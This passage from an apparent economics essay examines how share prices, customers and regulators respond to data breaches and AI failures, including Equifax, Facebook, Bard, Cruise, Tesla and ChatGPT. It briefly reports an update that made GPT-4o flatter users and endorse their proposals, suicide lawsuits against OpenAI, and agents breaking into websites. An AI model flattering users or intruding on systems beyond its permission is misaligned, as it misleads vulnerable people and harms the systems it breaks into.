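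If a severe attack costs a company 3.56% whether the company discloses it or someone else exposes it, the penalty does not deter concealment, and even a small chance of escaping detection makes concealment worth trying. Amir and colleagues point out that disclosure almost automatically brings lawsuits, which gives managers another reason to wait.

Managers can also profit personally from the delay. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public. Managers were less likely to trade on what they knew when state law clearly required the company to report the attack.

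Averages based on disclosed attacks are therefore probably too low for attacks in general. Researchers can't tell by how much, because they never observe the attacks that stayed secret. Those attacks did not damage the companies' reputations, however much other harm they did.

Studying filings that companies have to make can reduce this problem. Ostertág and Stanek, in *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, examined 48 filings under the SEC's four-day rule for material cyberattacks. Share prices fell by an average of 3.1% in the five days after a filing and were down 2.7% after twenty days. Without four filings by industrial companies, whose shares fell by 21% in five days, the average falls would be 1.4% and 0.3%. Two of the companies in the sample soon went bankrupt, largely for other reasons.

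### How small the typical loss is

*Much Ado about Nothing* (2019), by Vernon Richardson, Rodney Smith and Marcia Watson, examined 827 breach disclosures by 417 companies and found an average loss of less than 0.3% of the company's value. Richardson wrote that the average company's expected loss seems to be smaller than the cost of preventing it. He quoted Jason Spaltro, then head of information security at Sony, who called accepting the risk a valid business decision: "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss."

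Spaltro applied the precaution rule correctly if his $1m figure was right and only Sony's losses counted. In 2011 intruders took data from about 77 million accounts on Sony's PlayStation Network, and the company put the cost at $171m. An average of companies' losses is little help in estimating the chance of a loss that size, and it leaves out what the account holders suffered.

Makridis (2021), in *Do data breaches damage reputation?*, tried to measure reputation more directly by estimating how much it contributes to each company's intangible value. Across 45 companies, the estimate rose by 26–29% after an average breach and fell by 5–9% after the largest and most prominent ones. In a memo for the think tank FDD (2020), he suggested that media coverage makes a brand more familiar. It seems unlikely that this would improve a company's reputation so much. Kamiya and colleagues found that attackers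 tend to hit prominent, highly valued companies, which might have gained in value anyway. Makridis's sample is also small. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, studied breaches that came as a surprise and found that both the companies' share prices and the value of their brands fell.

The event studies nevertheless agree fairly well on the general size of the loss.

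| Study | Events | Average loss around the news |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson and co-authors | 827 disclosures | Less than 0.3% |
| Dewan and Ali | 776 news reports | 0.3% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 incidents | 0.7% |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 attacks | 0.8% |
| Ostertág and Stanek | 48 filings about material attacks | 3.1% |

The evidence suggests that breaches cause a small loss on average, probably below 1%, with a few very large losses. When the typical loss is this small, companies have little reason to spend heavily on security to avoid an ordinary breach. Makridis drew the same conclusion, particularly for small and medium-sized breaches. The rare disasters should worry managers more, but only if they believe one could happen to their company.

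### What customers did

In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that hackers had been stealing card details from Home Depot, the largest home-improvement chain in the United States. They had taken 56 million card numbers over several months without the company noticing. Hydari, Liang and Telang's *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) used debit-card records from a large bank to find out whether customers then shopped elsewhere.

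Every Home Depot store was affected at once, so the researchers had no unaffected stores to use as a comparison. Instead, they compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. Angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. Over the eleven weeks from the disclosure, the researchers found no difference in sales between the two groups.

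The estimate is imprecise. Sales at stores with a close competitor could have fallen by as much as 16% or risen by 19%, relative to sales at stores without one. The data on visits are more informative, ruling out a relative fall of more than about 5%. The comparison would also miss customers who avoided all Home Depot stores or switched from debit cards to cash. But Home Depot reported that sales at its established US stores grew by 5.8% that quarter, so a large nationwide boycott is unlikely.

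Customers may have had little reason to be angry. Under US law, a bank usually has to prove that a disputed card payment was authorised, so it bears most of the cost of fraud. Hydari and colleagues contrast this with Britain in the early 1990s, where banks could insist that their systems were infallible and blame the customer. According to the security researcher Ross Anderson, American banks had better security while spending less, because they bore the losses.

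Home Depot had also been warned by an attack on Target, another large retailer, the year before, in which hackers used a version of the same malicious software. Target's shares fell 2.2% on the day it disclosed the attack, and its operating profit for the next year was $1.6bn lower, according to Kamiya and colleagues. Target's expansion into Canada was failing at the same time, so the breach was only one of its problems. Hydari and colleagues note that Target's example apparently did not lead Home Depot to improve its security in time.

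Other customers did change their behaviour. Hydari and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika of a retailer after hackers breached one of its sales channels. Customers spent less through that channel, but some moved to the retailer's other channels, and the effect faded with time. In *When the Data Are Out*, Dana Turjeman and Fred Feinberg studied a matchmaking site for people seeking extramarital affairs, where exposure could end a marriage. After the breach, users searched and messaged less, and more of them deleted their photos, according to Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019).

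Banks seem to suffer more. Lending, Minnick and Schorno, cited by Maréchal and colleagues, found that banks lost deposits after a breach and other companies lost sales. Share prices were 3.5% lower than expected a year later. Depositors can move their money to another bank that offers much the same service, and they may doubt that their savings are safe at a bank that cannot protect data.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

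Facebook's best-known scandal began with data collection that its rules allowed at the time. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed it, and it collected information about their friends as well. Kogan passed on data about as many as 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Facebook learned of this in 2015 and told the firm to delete the data, but it did not inform the users.

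On 17 March 2018, *The Observer* and *The New York Times* published the account of a former Cambridge Analytica employee. Politicians in Europe and the United States demanded answers, and a campaign to delete Facebook spread online. Facebook's share price fell quickly and then recovered.

| Date in 2018 | Facebook's closing price | Change since 16 March | S&P 500 over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
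| 16 March, last close before the reports | $185.09 | | |
| 20 March | $168.15 | −9.2% | −1.3% |
| 27 March, lowest close that spring | $152.22 | −17.8% | −5.1% |
| 10 May | $185.53 | +0.2% | −1.1% |
| 25 July | $217.50 | +17.5% | +3.4% |
| 26 July | $176.26 | −4.8% | +3.1% |

An event study of the first two days of the Cambridge Analytica scandal in March 2018 would have found that Facebook lost more than $40bn in market value, but one that ran until 10 May would have found no loss. On 25 April, Facebook reported that first-quarter advertising revenue was 50% higher than a year earlier and that daily users had risen from 1.40 billion to 1.45 billion in three months. The shares rose 9% the next day, evidently because investors had feared that users or advertisers would leave.

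The scandal may still have hurt Facebook's share price later. On 26 July the shares fell 19%, erasing about $119bn of market value, after the company warned that revenue would grow more slowly and costs would rise. Its finance chief blamed exchange rates, a shift to a format that carried less advertising, and the greater choice over privacy that Facebook was giving its users. By the end of the year the shares were 29% below their price before the scandal, while the market was down 9%. By then Facebook had also suffered a breach affecting about 30 million accounts and faced other damaging stories, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to Cambridge Analytica.

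The business itself shows less damage. Daily users in the United States and Canada stayed at about 185 million throughout 2018. In Europe they fell from 282 million to 278 million as a strict new privacy law took effect, then returned to 282 million by the end of the year. Advertising revenue grew by 38% to $55bn, slower than the 49% of the year before but still fast for a company of that size.

Advertisers, who were Facebook's paying customers, had little reason to leave as long as users stayed. They were buying access to people Facebook knew a great deal about, and the scandal had shown how much it knew.

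In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5bn to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had broken an earlier privacy agreement, and another $100m to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the risk that user data would be misused. The $5bn was many times larger than any previous privacy fine, but less than three months of Facebook's 2018 profit.

When *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 12 July that the commissioners had approved the settlement, Facebook's shares rose 1.8%. That added about $10bn to its value, twice the fine. The company had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3bn to $5bn, so the size was no surprise. Investors may have been relieved that the dispute was ending without harsher limits on how Facebook could use data. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it left the business model intact.

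Cambridge Analytica, by contrast, announced in May 2018 that it was closing because the news coverage had driven away nearly all its customers and suppliers. A political campaign could easily hire another consultancy, and keeping this one would have been embarrassing.

### Equifax

Equifax collects information about people's debts and payments and sells it to lenders, who use it to decide whether to lend. On 7 September 2017 it announced that hackers had taken names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. They had used a software flaw for which a patch had been available since March. The breach exposed the data of 147 million people (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2024). Most of them had never chosen to deal with Equifax, and they could not move their files to another company.

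Equifax was punished more heavily than would be expected if only trading partners could punish a company. Its shares fell 14% the day after it disclosed its breach in September 2017 and were down 35% by 15 September, which erased about $6bn of its market value. The chief executive left that month. When Equifax settled with federal regulators and most of the states in July 2019, its shares were still slightly below their price before the breach, although the market had risen by about a fifth.

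But the lenders mostly stayed with Equifax. Its revenue grew by 7% in 2017, about 1.5% in 2018 and 3% in 2019. Equifax probably lost some business, though a weaker mortgage market also held back growth. US mortgage lenders usually buy reports from all three big credit bureaus, so they could not simply replace Equifax with one of the others.

Much of the penalty came from legal action and repairs. By spring 2019 Equifax had recorded about $1.4bn in costs, including money set aside for the settlement. This was roughly a quarter of the initial fall in its market value, and investors had probably feared higher costs. The settlement could cost up to $700m, or less than $5 for each person whose data was exposed. Vaaler and Greenwood note that lawyers generally consider such penalties too small to make companies spend more on protecting data.

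The people affected could protect themselves, but doing so hardly punished Equifax. Many froze their credit files, which stops lenders from opening new accounts in their name. According to *Prior Fraud Exposure and Precautionary Credit Market* (2022), people who had already suffered identity theft were slower to do this than earlier victims of a data breach, but placed more freezes over the following quarters. They also seem to have closed more credit-card accounts, although that estimate is uncertain. If so, card companies lost some business even though they had not been hacked.

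An Equifax manager later went to prison for insider trading, having sold shares before the company announced the breach. That kind of punishment falls on the person who made the decision, but nobody was jailed for the failure to install the patch.

### What people say about privacy and what they do

After the Cambridge Analytica reports, many people said they were angry, but the number of Facebook users kept growing. Researchers call this gap between stated concern and behaviour the *privacy paradox*. In an experiment at MIT, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker offered students a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. Most students handed them over, whatever they had said about privacy.

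Customers may stay with a company after a scandal because they care less about privacy than they claim. If so, the market is working, and the company has done something its customers consider minor. But they may also stay because they don't know what the company does with their data, or because they think the damage is already done. The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches* describes a study in which a third of customers returned after a breach without changing their passwords, and more than half returned after making some changes. The researchers suspect "privacy fatigue", the belief that trying to keep data secure is futile.

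People also respond in ways that user counts don't measure. In a Pew Research Center survey in mid-2018, 54% of adult American Facebook users said they had adjusted their privacy settings in the past year, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phones. Some of these answers may be exaggerated, and many of the people who took a break came back. Still, users who log in less often and share less are worth less to advertisers.

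The strongest objection to reading the figures as loyalty is that Facebook's users had no real alternative. People find a social network useful because their friends are on it, so someone who leaves alone loses touch with them and gains little privacy. Two obvious alternatives, Instagram and WhatsApp, belonged to Facebook. In an experiment in late 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that the typical user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. A user who valued privacy at $50 a month could therefore feel badly treated and still stay.

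In April 2021, Apple made it much easier to refuse by requiring apps on its phones to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, which took one tap and didn't require them to give up contact with friends on Facebook. Facebook's parent company, Meta, estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10bn, twice what it had paid the Federal Trade Commission.

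## AI product failures and share prices

Researchers have published far fewer event studies of AI failures than of data breaches. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) argues that nobody knows what AI incidents cost because nobody tracks and measures them consistently. Most recorded failures also happened at companies too large for event studies to work well. Of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla matched to US-listed companies, 238 were at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla or Microsoft.

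### What the event studies found

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that share prices fell. The falls were larger for small companies than for large ones, and larger for recent failures than for older ones. Accuracy failures caused the largest falls, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. The researchers describe their study as the first of its kind.

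That order is roughly what we would expect from Klein and Leffler's argument. An inaccurate product lets down the customer who paid for it, while an unfair one often hurts somebody else, such as a job applicant. But with 120 failures divided into four types, there are only about 30 of each. If share prices vary by 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons, two groups of 30 would have to differ by about 1.3 percentage points over three days for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That is more than the average loss after a data breach. Some neighbouring types could easily change places in another sample.

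Accuracy failures can also cost a company money directly, regardless of its reputation. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it was closing its house-buying business after its pricing algorithm had overpaid for houses, and its shares fell 25% the next day. Zillow had lost money on the houses and given up a business that investors had expected to grow, which could explain most of the fall without any loss of trust.

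Small companies' larger percentage losses don't necessarily mean that investors punish them more harshly, because the same loss in dollars is a larger percentage of a smaller company's value. Investors seem to react more strongly to AI failures than they used to, whereas Telang and Wattal found hints that software flaws bothered investors less as announcements became routine. The difference may be that AI now matters more to companies' profits.

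In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) studied five US companies and found a much larger loss, with an average short-term abnormal return of −21%. This is close to the average first-day fall after accounting fraud is discovered, and more than twenty times the typical loss from a data breach.

Ordinary price movements can't explain a 21% fall. With the same noise of 1.5% a day, the average three-day return for five companies would have a standard error of only 1.2%. However, a single disaster could account for most of the average. In August 2012 faulty trading software cost the brokerage Knight Capital about $440m in 45 minutes, and its shares lost 75% of their value in two days. Knight's software was not AI in the modern sense, but a sample of AI failures could contain a similar case. If one company fell by 75%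 and the other four by 7.5% each, the average would be −21%, even though the typical company lost 7.5%. A test based on the differences between the five companies would then give a t-statistic of about −1.6, when statistical significance in a sample that small requires about −2.8.

Selection bias makes the problem worse, because researchers are more likely to hear of a failure that caused a company's share price to fall sharply than of one that went unnoticed. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of regulators' websites that found 20 algorithmic trading errors since 2010, none of which appeared in any of four prominent AI incident databases.

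Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without them. The incidents may not be the cause, since poor management could produce both the incidents and the weak finances. McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that banks investing more in AI had higher operational losses relative to their assets, especially if they managed risk badly. Data from five companies can show that an AI failure sometimes coincides with a very large loss, but not that a bank should expect a loss of 21%.

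Allmendinger and colleagues report that Tianqi Jiang, Jordan Neyland, Zhao Wang and Fan Zhang (2026) found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. One explanation is that the warning had already lowered the price, so an event study of the failure misses part of the loss, as it does after a leak. Cao, Liu and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that companies disclosing AI risks had a higher risk of extreme losses, so the warnings evidently contained information.

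Another explanation is that shareholders who were warned have a weaker case if they sue for being misled, which lowers the expected legal penalty. Companies that disclose more may also be larger, and Song and colleagues found smaller falls at large companies. If the warning itself reduces the fall in share price, companies can protect themselves cheaply, because a vague sentence in an annual report costs much less than another month of testing.

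Investors may lower the share prices of careless companies before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examines the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It compares companies by their ESG scores, which rate environmental, social and governance practices. Shares in companies with low scores lagged those in companies with high scores by four percentage points, after allowing for how much AI might raise each company's productivity. Most of the gap came from the social scores, particularly those for privacy and data security. This is the best evidence so far that investors price in AI risk in advance, but it covers only two weeks, during which US inflation figures and an interest-rate decision also moved share prices.

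### Bard, Gemini and the fear of falling behind

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. In a promotional animation, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken one with a different telescope in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day.

A year later, when users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers, it produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms. Google had tried to make its pictures of people more diverse but had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. On 22 February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The share price fell sharply two trading days later.

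| | Bard error | Gemini images |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's largest one-day fall | −7.7% (8 February 2023) | −4.4% (26 February 2024) |
| S&P 500 on the same day | −1.1% | −0.4% |
| Value lost that day | About $100bn | About $80bn |
| Lowest close in the following weeks, compared with the day before the fall | −17% (24 February) | −9% (6 March) |
| First close above the earlier price | 6 April 2023 | 18 March 2024 |

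Alphabet's shares took about two months to recover from the Bard fall and three weeks to recover from the Gemini fall. The size of each loss depends somewhat on the dates used to measure it. Alphabet had gained 4.6% on the day before the Bard fall, so its loss from 6 February to the close on 8 February was only 3.4%. Over the two days on which Google withdrew Gemini's pictures of people and apologised, Alphabet's shares rose about 1% while the market rose about 2%, so a study with a short window around the withdrawal would have missed most of the fall.

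*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of failures by chatbots and similar systems, names Bard as the more significant of only two cases in which the main harm to the company was financial. But Bard's wrong answer about a telescope harmed hardly anyone. Dividing $100bn by the harm to others would give a λ in the thousands or millions, which makes no sense as a price for that harm, so investors must have been worried about something else.

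Investors were most likely worried that Google was losing the race to build AI into search. Microsoft had demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology on 7 February, and Google's presentation in Paris the next day disappointed many viewers. Google's search advertising had brought in $162bn in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue, so even a small chance of losing that business could justify a large fall in the share price. Search revenue grew by about 8% in 2023. When Google presented a long list of AI products that May, Alphabet's shares rose more than 8% in two days.

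Microsoft's experience supports this reading. On 13 February a software engineer, Dmitri Brereton, pointed out that Bing had also made mistakes in its launch demonstration, including misstating a company's financial results. Those errors were at least as serious as Bard's, yet Microsoft's shares rose 3% that day. Investors saw Microsoft as the challenger, with little search business to lose. The comparison is imperfect, because three days later *The New York Times* published a disturbing conversation in which Bing's chatbot declared its love for a reporter, and over two days Microsoft's shares did about 2.5 percentage points worse than the market. Investors may have been penalising Microsoft for the chatbot's behaviour, or the gap may have been ordinary fluctuation.

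The Gemini case is harder to interpret. Some analysts feared that part of the public would stop trusting Google's AI, which would be a reputational loss in the ordinary sense. Others saw the episode as another sign that Google was trailing its rivals. The shares passed their earlier price on the day Bloomberg reported that Apple was in talks to put Gemini on the iPhone. The pictures had evidently not deterred Apple, one of the most valuable customers Google could win.

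Studies of AI news in general also find that investors pay close attention to who is getting ahead. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that companies whose shares tend to rise with AI stocks outperformed companies whose shares do not by a wider margin around major model releases, measured from five days before to ten days after. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study using three-day windows, found that after one piece of AI news in February 2026, shares fell most at companies whose revenue the technology most directly threatened.

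Whether a fall in share price encourages caution depends on its cause. A company that loses $100bn because its product looks unsafe should test more, but one that loses the same amount because it looks slow has a reason to release its next product sooner. An event study would show the same loss in both cases. After the error in Bard's demonstration, a cautious manager could have concluded that Google should check its demonstrations more carefully, which takes little effort, and that delaying releases was too risky.

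### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, and played a video of the accident. The department later said that the video had stopped before the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that Cruise's staff had relied on the video to show what happened instead of describing it. Internet problems probably kept the officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them about the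 dragging.

On 24 October 2023 the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Its main reasons were the danger to the public and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. Within days Cruise had stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10bn since 2016.

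GM's share price is a poor measure of what the scandal cost. The shares fell about 2% on the day of the suspension, while the market rose 0.7%. But GM also published its quarterly results that morning and withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, and workers walked out at one of its most profitable factories. Cruise was losing more than $700m a quarter, so investors had reason to favor shrinking it. GM's shares rose 9% in a day in late November, when it announced lower spending on Cruise and a $10bn share buyback.

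Cruise cut the value it placed on its employees' shares by more than half in the months after the accident. Microsoft, an investor in Cruise, expected to write off about $800m when GM pulled out. The restructuring at the end of 2023 accounts for the $478m that Chincholikar and Chawla found in GM's filings. Cruise's fines were much smaller, at about $2.1m in total. They included $1.5m from the federal road safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for giving that regulator a false report. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8m and $12m.

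If the scandal accounts for even a tenth of Microsoft's write-off, one outside investor lost several times what the victim received. The victim was a pedestrian with no business to withdraw, so the evidence from pollution and financial misconduct suggests that her injuries should have cost the company little beyond fines and damages. The losses were larger because Cruise could not operate without the state's permission. The department acted for people who had no other way to punish Cruise. It refused to deal with a company it no longer trusted, which is neither a fine nor a market penalty.

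Nobody can say how much of Cruise's collapse was due to the accident, how much to the company's incomplete account of it, and how much to the money it was already losing. The human driver had caused the initial collision, and a full account might have led to a milder response. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money that expansion would take. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept carrying passengers in San Francisco and expanded while Cruise's cars were off the road.

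### Tesla

Tesla's cars have been in many more recorded accidents than Cruise's, and its shareholders have done very well. Tesla accounts for 36 of Chincholikar and Chawla's 307 incidents. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in ways the company could have foreseen. At the end of 2025 investors valued Tesla at about $1.5tn, roughly twenty times GM's value.

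Tesla's share price on four days with prominent news about its driving software shows no consistent penalty.

| Date | News | Tesla | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | Recall of about 363,000 cars with "Full Self-Driving" software | −5.7% | −1.4% |
| 13 December 2023 | Recall of about 2 million cars with Autopilot | +1.0% | +1.4% |
| 23 June 2025 | First trading day after the launch of a robotaxi service in Texas, with videos of driving errors | +8.2% | +1.0% |
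| 1 August 2025 | Jury orders Tesla to pay $243m over a fatal Autopilot crash | −1.8% | −1.6% |

Tesla's shares usually move about twice as much as the market. On that basis, the abnormal returns for the two recalls and the verdict were about −2.9%, −1.8% and +1.4%, an average of −1.1%. Tesla's share price also moves by perhaps 3.5% a day for other reasons, so an average this small over three days of news could easily be chance. Even a study of all 36 incidents could reliably detect an average loss only if it were about 2% or more over three days, which is $20bn per incident for a company worth $1tn.

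The figures don't prove that Tesla escapes punishment, but there are good reasons to think the punishment is light. Tesla carried out the recalls by updating the cars' software over the internet, which cost far less than repairing two million cars in a garage. It tells drivers to supervise the system at all times, so it can blame them when they don't. Investors have also known about the crashes for years and have already allowed for most of what they would learn from another one.

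Many shareholders are betting that Tesla will eventually sell driverless transport on a huge scale. In June 2025, passengers filmed its new robotaxis making mistakes, including one that drove on the wrong side of the road, and the regulator asked Tesla about the videos. The shares still rose 8%, because the launch had moved Tesla closer to the driverless business that investors were betting on.

In August 2025, a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243m for harm to a third party, a young woman killed in a crash while standing beside a parked car. The award was only about 0.025% of Tesla's market value.

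The permit probably explains much of the contrast with Cruise. California requires companies to have a permit to run driverless taxis, and can withdraw it. Tesla could sell driver assistance to the public without a comparable permit because the law treated the person behind the wheel as the driver. A regulator that wanted changes had to investigate, often for years, and then negotiate a recall. Someone who studied only Cruise would expect the market to punish dangerous driving severely, even though Tesla's case suggests almost no punishment.

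### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. It is the first publicly traded company whose main business is developing frontier models and which built much of its reputation on safety. News about Anthropic's models ought to show up much more clearly in its share price than news about Alphabet's models does in Alphabet's, because Alphabet's price also reflects advertising, phones and cloud computing.

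The effect of the first safety news on Anthropic's share price can't be measured, because there was no earlier market price to compare with. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, according to Nolan. The shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the price at which Anthropic had sold them, but that gain mostly reflects how cautiously the company and its banks had set the price.

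A better test came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Its shares opened about 7% higher. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). That rise is too large to be explained by ordinary market movement, so the abnormal return was clearly positive. If the delay caused the rise, investors rewarded Anthropic for slowing down.

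There are several reasons to doubt this. More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened, although investors had already had time to read the announcement. The shares had also risen by more than 10% in the previous session, before Anthropic announced a delay. Over the weekend, rumours spread that the company had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought them exaggerated. Because the market was closed over the weekend, Monday's opening price reflected both the rumours and the delay.

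The two pieces of news could have reinforced each other. A company that stops to secure its next model may be hinting that the model is very powerful, and even investors who don't care about safety would pay more for its shares. The announcement also proposed rules that would bind Anthropic's competitors. A rise in the share price therefore does not show that investors value caution for its own sake.

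The shares kept climbing that week, and reports gave other reasons for the rise. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, pointed to favourable analysts and the coming launch of futures, which let traders bet on the price. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, noted that the company was also about to join the Nasdaq-100 index. Funds that track the index must buy shares in every company that joins. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), the price reached a record on 3 December while investors were weighing the effect of recent AI advances on cryptography.

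New shares are also unusually volatile. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and fell to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85. Employees and early investors in a newly listed company usually have to wait months before they can sell all their shares, so relatively few are available and modest orders can move the price a lot. Moadel expects the end of these restrictions to test the recent gains.

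Anthropic had traded for only six days before it announced the delay, and an event study normally needs at least 90. A standard deviation of 8% for its ordinary daily movements is a guess, but it fits the first weeks of trading. On that assumption, the 7% rise at the opening was not unusual, and the full day's gain was borderline statistically significant. If investors added 2% to Anthropic's value each time it showed restraint, it would take about sixty separate announcements to be reasonably sure of the effect with that much noise.

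## Users, business customers, staff and investors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all trained frontier models for years without a public share price, so event studies can't measure what their failures cost them in that time. There is other evidence of how users, business customers, staff and investors responded. Analytics firms estimate how many people delete an app, businesses say in surveys why they change supplier, some employees explain publicly why they resigned, and private investors revalue a company each time it raises money.

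### Why users stay

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). CTV News reported that the company passed 900 million in late February 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a total of 1.2 billion, which may include users of its other products.

| Date | Weekly users | Some of OpenAI's troubles since the previous figure |
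|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100m | |
| October 2025 | Over 800m | Sycophantic GPT-4o update; first suicide lawsuit |
| Late February 2026 | 900m | Seven more lawsuits over suicides and mental-health crises |
| September 2026 | 1.2bn | Boycott over a Pentagon contract; agents' break-ins at Hugging Face and Australian government websites |

The number of users grew eightfold in about two years and by another 50% the following year. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion sooner, and the press blamed competition for the delay. The failures may still have driven some users away. If they had driven away 50 million people, OpenAI would have reached 1.2 billion users instead of 1.25 billion, and nobody outside the company would have noticed.

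Users can judge whether an answer is helpful or offensive, but not how thoroughly the company tested the model or what the model tells other people. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it began flattering people and endorsing almost anything they proposed. Many users complained that this made it unusable, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). The company later admitted that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. It had released the update partly because people in a small trial seemed to like it.

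Four months later OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less warm. Users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI quickly brought it back for paying customers. That same month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Some customers therefore wanted back a model that other people considered dangerous. A company that listened only to its customers could have concluded that its models should be more agreeable, but not too obviously flattering.

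The typical user would lose little by leaving a chatbot. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, reports how much American adults would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median user wanted $11.40, although a minority wanted far more and the average was $124.50. Because these amounts are for giving up every chatbot, the typical user should want less to switch from one to another, and far less than the $100 or so that the typical user wanted for leaving Facebook.

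Mark Egan and colleagues used card payments to study the American consumers who pay for AI, about 2.9% of all consumers. The four main providers kept only 20–45% of their subscribers for a year, according to Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*. Switching increased around the release of major new models, which suggests that these customers mostly choose providers for their capability. But card records cannot show why a customer left, as Nordqvist (2026) pointed out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, and they leave out everyone who uses a free version. ChatGPT users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) rated its interface and how well it fitted into their work above the quality of its answers.

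Lock-in protected CrowdStrike, but ChatGPT's users stayed even though they could have left within minutes. Most had probably never experienced the failures they read about, and had no reason to think another chatbot was safer.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The largest boycott of an AI developer began as a political protest. Early in 2026, the organisers of QuitGPT objected to a donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting President Trump, and to US immigration enforcement's use of an OpenAI model to screen résumés. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, the organisers counted more than 17,000 pledges to cancel, a number outsiders could not easily verify.

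The campaign grew much bigger after 27 February, when Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, lost its Pentagon contract. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to those Anthropic wanted, but many users saw OpenAI as taking advantage of a rival's principles. The people who left were objecting to what the government might do to others with the technology, not to a product failure, so this was a rare test of whether customers will act on behalf of third parties.

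US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February were almost four times the previous day's total, a rise of 295%, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Over the first four days, uninstalls were three times the previous month's rate. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of people, but if one user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, four days at triple that rate would remove an extra 0.8% of users.

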